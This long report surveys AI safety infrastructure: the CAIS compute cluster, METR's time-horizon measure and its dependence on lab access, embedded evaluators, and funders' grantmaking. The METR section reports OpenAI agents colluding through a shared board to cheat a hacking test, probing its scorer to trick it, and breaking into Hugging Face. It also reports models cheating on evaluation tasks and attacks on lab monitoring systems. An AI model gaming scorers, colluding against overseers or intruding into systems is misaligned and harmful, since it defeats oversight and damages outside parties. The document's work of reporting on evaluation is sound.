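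The cluster has 256 of these chips, in 32 machines of eight, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Fast connections between the machines let researchers use several of them for one experiment. If each chip cost $1.50 an hour to rent, the whole cluster would cost about $3.4 million a year. Users pay nothing, and the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page says a dedicated team helps them.

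An April 2025 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* says that the scheme is primarily for professors and was taking no new applications at the time. Even when applications are open, an independent researcher or a student without a professor's support may have little chance of using the cluster. The centre still featured it on its website in June 2026.

Users need the centre's approval for each new project. The centre's *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves AI's general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks, even if the improvement also makes AI safer. For example, a project that made a model's medical advice less dangerous by improving its reasoning would not qualify, but a method that made the model refuse dangerous requests without making it more capable could qualify.

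The rule keeps donated computing power away from research that AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to do. It also leaves the centre's staff to decide what counts as safety research, and many projects are hard to classify. For instance, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could help people supervise the model, but also help them train a more capable one.

The centre says the cluster has supported numerous projects. It asks users to acknowledge the cluster in their papers, so an outsider could find and count those papers. As with the training programmes, following up rejected applicants would help to show how many of the projects could have gone ahead without the cluster.

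## METR: an outside evaluator that needs the labs' cooperation

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that mainly does research rather than training people. It studies AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Nearly all of this work requires models, records or staff time that only the frontier labs can provide.

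### Origins, staff and money

METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and it became a separate non-profit that December. Also in September, it published a description of responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

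In late November 2026, METR listed 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Donations provide most of its income. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as much as BlueDot has raised in total. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though Apart and BlueDot have relied heavily on it.

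METR has strict rules about money from the companies it studies:

- It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments.
- It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that those employees direct.
- It does accept access to models and a large amount of free use of them.

The second rule used to be looser. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Beth Barnes said METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule probably costs METR a good deal, because many of the rich people worried about AI are lab employees. Barnes, who became METR's head of research in April 2024, also said that fundraising limited METR's hiring, since AI companies pay so much.

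### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the model the same tasks. The model nearly always succeeds at the shortest tasks and nearly always fails at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steep the curve is.

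Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1. It would complete 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. An employer who needed the model to succeed 80% of the time could trust it only with tasks of up to 30 minutes.

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It compares models with professionals who are new to the code, so an employee who knew it well would be faster. The estimates are also imprecise. Three months later, METR's best guess for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

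Models have since become too capable for METR to measure reliably with these tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. Few of the tasks take people that long, and shorter ones can't be used to tell the best models apart. With *b* at 1 again, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 97%. Only the few very long tasks would show a clear difference, so one or two lucky results on them can move the estimate by many hours.

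Cheating causes another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For example, a model might pass 60% of four-hour tasks but cheat on a third of those it passed. Its horizon is over four hours if METR counts the cheats as successes, but under four hours if METR counts them as failures, because the pass rate drops to 40%.

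### What the labs provide

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of models and companies, 19 of which involved a company's cooperation. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Without a company's cooperation, METR could still pay to use a closed model after its release, but it couldn't test models that the company hadn't released or used only internally. It also couldn't see a closed model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers.

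For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw chain of thought, and a version it called "railfree", presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. The terms were the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR discloses this at the top of both reports, but readers can't tell whether the condition changed anything.

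METR had used a better arrangement earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on the companies to say whether the redactions matter.

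### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR published a proposal for independent investigations a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training had produced them.

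OpenAI let three researchers into its San Francisco headquarters the next day, 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw chain of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

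The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps, for six days in total. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over that time. They didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the report would probably have been wrong about important parts of the incident.

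The main findings, as Greenblatt summarised them, were:

- About 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, used a shared message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skill.
- The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it.
- The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and equipment the group could share.
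- The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.
- An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The third finding overturned the first explanation of the attack. The researchers could establish it because they had the agents' reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained from Hugging Face's side.

Besides the limit to 7 to 13 July, their agreement with OpenAI confined them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had got into its systems, or its plans to prevent a repeat. The Indian Express quoted Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was.

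The researchers also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own staff had no access either. The researchers could read what the agents had written, but couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way in slightly different circumstances.

The researchers had so little time that they relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. Wijk called the AI's analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, though the researchers saw no evidence that the AI had understated the deception on purpose. But one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out on LessWrong that the method would fail badly if models really were cooperating against their overseers.

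OpenAI could remove information from the report. Greenblatt and his colleagues say at the start that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. To remove anything, OpenAI must have seen the report in advance, though neither the opening statement nor Greenblatt's summary mentions a right to delay or block publication. METR, by contrast, did not see OpenAI's own report before both were published on the same day, and did not check its claims.

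### Access that a company can withdraw

METR could easily have paid for the inquiry, since the $400,000 of free computing was about 0.6% of the money it had just raised. But only OpenAI could provide the transcripts, so refusing the labs' money solves only part of the problem. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR next time. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Evaluators who know this might soften their wording without being asked.

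METR has published unflattering findings about the labs. In March 2026, one of its staff reported on three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and described several new weaknesses. In October, METR published a similar study of OpenAI's systems, on which one METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks. Both companies kept working with METR, but these were faults they could fix and probably wanted to know about. They might react differently if METR concluded, just before a model's launch, that it was too dangerous to release.

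Labs also have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models, and had later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

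The point about authority is correct, since METR can publish its findings but can't make a lab do anything. The social ties are harder to judge, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other. An independence rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave METR without any qualified evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the labs

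Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

More than 100 researchers and others had already responded to the two promises on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also said frontier labs should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

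Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not seem to meet these conditions. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

METR is a better fit. Anthropic said on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. That is more than a fifth of the number of technical staff METR listed in November, which supports Gyges's point about staffing.

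OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests.

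The published terms vary a good deal:

| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | three people | six people | six people |
| Time | six days | ongoing | four months |
| Conversations with staff | OpenAI arranged them | staff may share almost anything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others if it is told |
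| Company's control over the report | redactions | redactions in categories fixed in advance, no veto | redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what staff say |

Apollo's last restriction matters most. If an engineer tells the team that someone skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

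These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept the promise.

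Employees may also hesitate to tell outside evaluators things their company would rather keep private. In October OpenAI dismissed three people on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, the dismissals will probably make some staff more cautious.

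### Apollo Research and the problem of payment

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn started with colleagues from MATS, does similar work to METR but may end up with a different kind of income. METR is a non-profit that depends on donors. CNBC describes evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce as mostly non-profits, but Apollo's website promotes a product called Watcher alongside its research and monitoring work. Selling Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on donors, but if Apollo sold much to a frontier lab, it would risk breaking the open letter's rule against other significant business with the companies it assesses.

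The start-up Goodfire shows how close such relationships can become. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

Laws requiring frontier labs to commission outside audits would create paying customers for evaluators and could stop a lab from ending an arrangement it disliked. But METR couldn't accept the fees without changing its rules, so the paid work would probably go to companies such as Accenture. A lab that chose its own auditor would have a reason to pick a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the lab.

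## Who pays: Coefficient Giving and the smaller funders

Coefficient Giving gives more money to AI safety than all the field's other philanthropic funders combined. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. About a dozen smaller funders supply the rest of the field's philanthropic money, and several started giving in 2026 or expect to give far more than they did in 2025.

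### The main funders

Some of the smaller funders are little known outside the field. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that works on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare. Astralis has staff in the UK, the US and Sweden and focuses on Europe and Asia. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee, pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 to start the GTR AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academic research.

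Manifund gave these estimates on 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | its plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | a guess, from $130M+ of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | "up to" this amount, for all its causes |
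| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | a guess |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | its first ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | €50M over three to seven years |
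| Manifund | $6M | $8M | its first ten months |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | $4M | money left when it closed |
| Total | about $566M | about $1,852M | |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even though its own giving more than doubles.

Both percentages are rough. Manifund counts some money twice, such as the $2 million or so that the Long-Term Future Fund put into Lightcone Commons, but the overlaps it mentions are small. Several rows include money for other causes, such as animal welfare in Macroscopic's case and other catastrophic risks in Coefficient's billion. The 2025 total leaves out Astralis and GTR. Astralis gave away just over $30 million in its first 18 months, and if all of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 69%. But the $409 million comes from Coefficient's public database, which doesn't list all of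 its grants. It omits, for instance, a $160 million grant in 2026 to an organisation called Resolution.

The 2026 figures are less reliable because many of them are plans. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money never seems to have arrived. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and without its $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Coefficient was also well short of its plan. By 1 November, its published grants for 2026 and three large ones it had announced separately came to about $527 million.

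Some funders also share donors, so counting funders overstates the number of donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and provided $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended. Moskovitz also promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million. A group that Coefficient turns down may therefore still receive Moskovitz's money, though different people will have judged its application.

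### How a large foundation chooses

Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research. Its staff decide which problems matter, look for people who could work on them, and recommend grants. It also has open calls for some kinds of work, including training programmes, events and shared offices, and aims to answer those applicants within three months.

Coefficient Giving has good reason to prefer large grants. In 2025 it made 232 grants averaging about $1.8 million. It has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, so to give away $1 billion a year, it would need each of them to grant about $23 million. At $50,000 per grant, that would be about 465 grants per person, or nearly two every working day. A foundation like this can make large grants or pay someone else to make small ones, as Coefficient now does with BlueDot.

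One of Coefficient's largest recent grants gives Redwood Research, whose staff helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, more than $70 million over two years. At about $35 million a year, the grant is as large as the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees in 2025. Redwood can hire people without worrying about whether it can pay them next spring. But if Coefficient stopped funding Redwood in 2028, hardly any other funder could replace the money.

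In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. It published a list of projects it wanted someone to take on, and offered three sizes of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea
- $2 million to $20 million to set up an organisation
- $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one

There is no deadline, but Coefficient may stop accepting submissions if it gets too many. It automatically rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated.

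Publishing a list helps capable founders who have no project idea of their own, and it tells them in advance that a funder is interested. It is less useful for ideas that nobody at Coefficient has had. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the August announcement of a much smaller fund, argues that many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The new fund takes applications from anyone and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

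### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, and on an algorithm that combines their judgements. It calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve recommenders used it to advise Tallinn.

Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation. The estimate falls as the organisation gets more money, because the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the tenth $100,000 for a nicer office. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders, based on how much money to entrust to each. The software then calculates how much each organisation would get. Recommenders argue with one another and change their numbers, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

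For example, suppose a donor trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, with $200,000 each. They score three applicants according to how much good the first and second $100,000 would do:

| | Ana, first $100,000 | Ana, second $100,000 | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Course | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Think tank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

They take turns spending $100,000 on whatever they now think is best. Ana starts with the laboratory (9), and Ben chooses the think tank (10). Ana then prefers the course (8) to a second payment to the laboratory (7). Ben gives the think tank its second payment (8). The laboratory and the course each get $100,000, and the think tank gets $200,000. The real software uses much smaller steps, so each recommender spends until the last dollar would do about equal good at every organisation on their list.

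A committee that averaged the scores would instead give the laboratory and the course $200,000 each and the think tank nothing, although Ben thinks the think tank is the best of the three. The average scores would be 8 and then 6 for the laboratory, 7 and then 5.5 for the course, and 5 and then 4 for the think tank. The S-process is meant to fund whatever at least one recommender is excited about, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

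The fund also includes a simulated recommender that uses everyone's average scores, so that applicants whom many people like a little have a chance too. In 2025, recommendations for MIRI, the field's oldest organisation, totalled $1,607,000. Three recommenders who focused particularly on human freedom accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and none came from the simulated recommender. By contrast, $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI came from the simulated recommender.

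These are recommendations, and some of the money is conditional. In 2025 Tallinn pledged about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million only as a match for other people's donations, including all but $215,000 of MIRI's money. The matching is meant to make grantees less dependent on one donor, but a group with few other supporters may never collect the full amount.

The main weakness is that the grants depend on a few people's numbers. If Ben is wrong about the think tank, the other recommenders can't outvote him. They can try to change his mind, and the donor can entrust less money to him or adjust the final amounts, but only if someone notices the mistake. The risk is reasonable if most of the value comes from a few unusual projects, but less so if some projects could do harm.

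### Public regranting

Manifund, where Apart appealed for money in 2025, makes the whole process public. Some of the money comes from ordinary donors, and the rest comes from regrantors, who each receive a budget from a larger donor and decide alone which projects to support. Applicants can have the money within days of a regrantor choosing their project.

Manifund moved about $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025, an average of about $41,000 each. Its Falcon Fund, which the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch runs, aims to decide within a week on grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

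Regrantors don't need anyone's agreement, so they can support an odd idea before it has any other backers. Donors can also read why a regrantor liked a project and how it turned out, which they usually can't do with a foundation. But applicants have to discuss their plans and finances where future employers and rivals can see, and no one has to reply to their applications.

Manifund hosts grantmaking.ai, which received 581 applications for small grants from its first $1 million. It funded 33 of them, or about 6%, with an average grant of $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no funding from it.

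### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for someone without an employer to ask for $40,000. It began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. It made 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024, then 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

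*Closing the LTFF*, by one of its managers, explains why they left. The fund had always relied on people who made grants alongside their main work in research or running organisations, and they now had other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants they were keenest on also carried legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because the money went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to politics. The manager had begun to avoid such grants and didn't want to keep doing so.

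The managers chose not to give the fund's name to a new team. They thought its reputation reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own.

They don't say why the number of grants had already fallen so far in 2025. Lack of money was probably one reason, since the fund cited it when it turned Apart down. The fund's managers were also part-time and losing interest, which probably contributed.

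The fund had about $3.7 million left. Most of this went to Lightcone Commons, for people who had already applied, and about $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. Lundin's team promises quarterly reports, which would be a clear improvement, because the old fund's last detailed report on its grants covered the period to March 2024.

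At the old fund's average grant size, $0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants. That is roughly as many as the old fund made in 2025, its worst full year, so the successor needs new donors soon. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, lists the new fund as open to donations in *Effective Altruism Funds* but hasn't evaluated it, so doesn't yet recommend it. No grants from the new fund were public by 1 November.

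Someone who would once have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund can now apply to BlueDot, which makes more small grants in a month than the fund did in most years. But BlueDot depends largely on Coefficient for funding, whereas the fund had many donors of its own.

### The disputed round of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was its largest so far and its most troubled. Applications closed on 22 April and the results came out on 30 September. The fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63.1 million in 115 grants.

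According to *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its recommenders into a main track that considers everything and two smaller tracks that concentrate on freedom and fairness. The Freedom Track had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million, but $31.2 million went through it, more than through any other track. Something similar happened in 2025, when three Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $14 million. This can happen because the algorithm lets donors trust whichever recommenders they find most convincing. But it makes the published budgets a poor guide for applicants and gives very few part-time evaluators control over a lot of money.

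The dispute was about a step outside the algorithm. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) later said that the panel only gave advice, and the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion. In September he acknowledged delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that the company had declined to handle some grants that the evaluators recommended.

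The company has good reason to ask for advice, since a careless project can damage other people's work and the S-process has no way for one recommender to stop another. Its choice of advisers is more questionable. The four that agreed to be named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them received recommendations from the same fund in 2025, ranging from $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety to $919,000 for FAR.AI. The other five are anonymous, and only the company's staff and the donors see what each adviser wrote. This secrecy lets advisers speak freely, but a rejected applicant can't find out whether a competitor for the same money opposed the grant.

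The fund also withdrew a recommendation after announcing it. On 3 October it said that John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had made public statements contrary to its values, and that the donors would not pay the rest of his grant. He had already received an instalment.

Two of the recommenders who evaluate applications have publicly criticised the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that he and his colleagues dealt with over 200 applications, although recommenders are supposed to spend only 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application including all discussion. He spent much longer and still felt short of time. The other recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but thought its decisions probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same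 money. Mowshowitz was more positive overall and thought better software could fix many of the problems.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, has built an alternative. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, and worked on the software for the S-process. In July 2026 he launched a platform that opens the S-process to any suitable donor. Habryka (2026) says in *Lightcone Commons* that people who give away at least $100,000 a year can join, and can choose whose advice to follow, bring their own evaluator or pick projects themselves.

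When two donors want to support the same project, each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. The platform prevents this by splitting the cost in proportion to how much each donor is giving away. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $66,700 and the smaller donor about $33,300. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

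The platform also differs from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in two ways that respond to the problems of 2026. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, which should give them more than nine minutes for each of the others. No one can block another donor's grant, though Habryka can refuse to send the money through his own charity or company. The donor would then have to pay the grantee directly.

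Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors give on their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. If donors paid the full fee on $45 million, evaluators would share $900,000. This income could attract good people into work that others do for little or no pay. But evaluators also earn more if they persuade donors to give more, whether or not the projects succeed.

Applying to several funders may not get an applicant several independent opinions, because some of the same people advise more than one of them. The 15 evaluators include Habryka himself; Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund; Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund; and Mowshowitz, who has also served four times at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, is also an evaluator. He was a Survival and Flourishing recommender in 2025, when MIRI received one of the largest sums, though nearly all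 of that money came from a track he was not on. If these people share a blind spot, every funder may reject an applicant who falls into it.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and donors were due to decide by about 23 October. By 1 November at least one grantee had announced its award, but the platform had published no results. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds, which would greatly help small organisations if the evaluators can keep up.

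### What this means for applicants

How long an applicant waits depends on the funder. Manifund's regrantors can decide in days. The GTR fund aims to give a first response within three weeks, and the Transformative AI Fund normally takes six to eight weeks but warns of longer delays. Coefficient may take three months. Someone who applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on the last day of the 2026 round waited 23 weeks for the result. A researcher with savings can wait that long, but an organisation with four staff and enough money for three months may have to lay people off before it gets an answer.

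The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a partial remedy. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have $400,000 to $500,000 that they can grant between rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons has a similar system. If one of its grantors gives a project $10,000 right away, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back to the grantor, who can then risk it on another project.

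These arrangements are useful, but they add another step, because in practice an applicant must first convince a Speculator. A Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in the next round, and over 95% of the applications that recommenders have evaluated had received a Speculation Grant.

Grants are delayed partly because very few people make them. An estimate from earlier in 2026 put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. The number is probably at or above the top of that range now, since Coefficient's AI teams alone have 43 people. If 60 people distributed the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each would be responsible for about $31 million.

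Funders disagree about whether hiring more grantmakers would solve the problem. *Closing the LTFF* argues that the main limit on granting billions of dollars is the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking leaves little time to develop that kind of judgement. The founders of the Transformative AI Fund think the field has too few organisations that could use the money, so they want to make starting one less risky. In both cases, the benefit of more staff depends on the size of the grant. More staff would clearly help the hundreds of people who want $30,000, since someone has to read their applications, but would do less to place $30 million if only a few groups could spend it well.

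Some work also falls outside the largest funder's interests. In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, stopped funding several areas, partly for reasons other than how much good the work would do. A group in such an area has to find a smaller funder that is interested in its work. Tallinn, for instance, wants to support liability laws for AI and limits on how fast it is developed, and Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems.

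A small funder can make a significant difference to an organisation of Apart's size. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted Apart $200,000 for six months of tests for manipulation by AI models. Apart had raised about $680,000 in total in the year before its 2025 appeal.

### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

Much of the new money comes from the success of the companies whose products safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it can give more if the company's shares rise. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's work on AI risks. Safety researchers cannot apply to the foundation for funding, so its staff choose whom to approach.

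Employees of AI companies may soon give more. Mowshowitz expects many of them to become donors once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what American philanthropists intend to give to all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be two to five times the total expected for 2026.

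The older funders also have ties to the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, under an earlier name, also invested. They may since have sold or given away some of their shares, but the people or bodies behind Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic have all had a financial interest in a company that their grantees study.

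There is little sign that this has made them protect Anthropic. Tallinn's published priorities include off-switches for AI and committees that could veto its development, and his pledge to match other people's gifts made up the largest share of MIRI's 2025 recommendation. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, which would be very bad for Anthropic's shareholders. Employees don't always share their employer's interests either, and more than a thousand at frontier companies signed the 2026 letter about pacing automated AI research.

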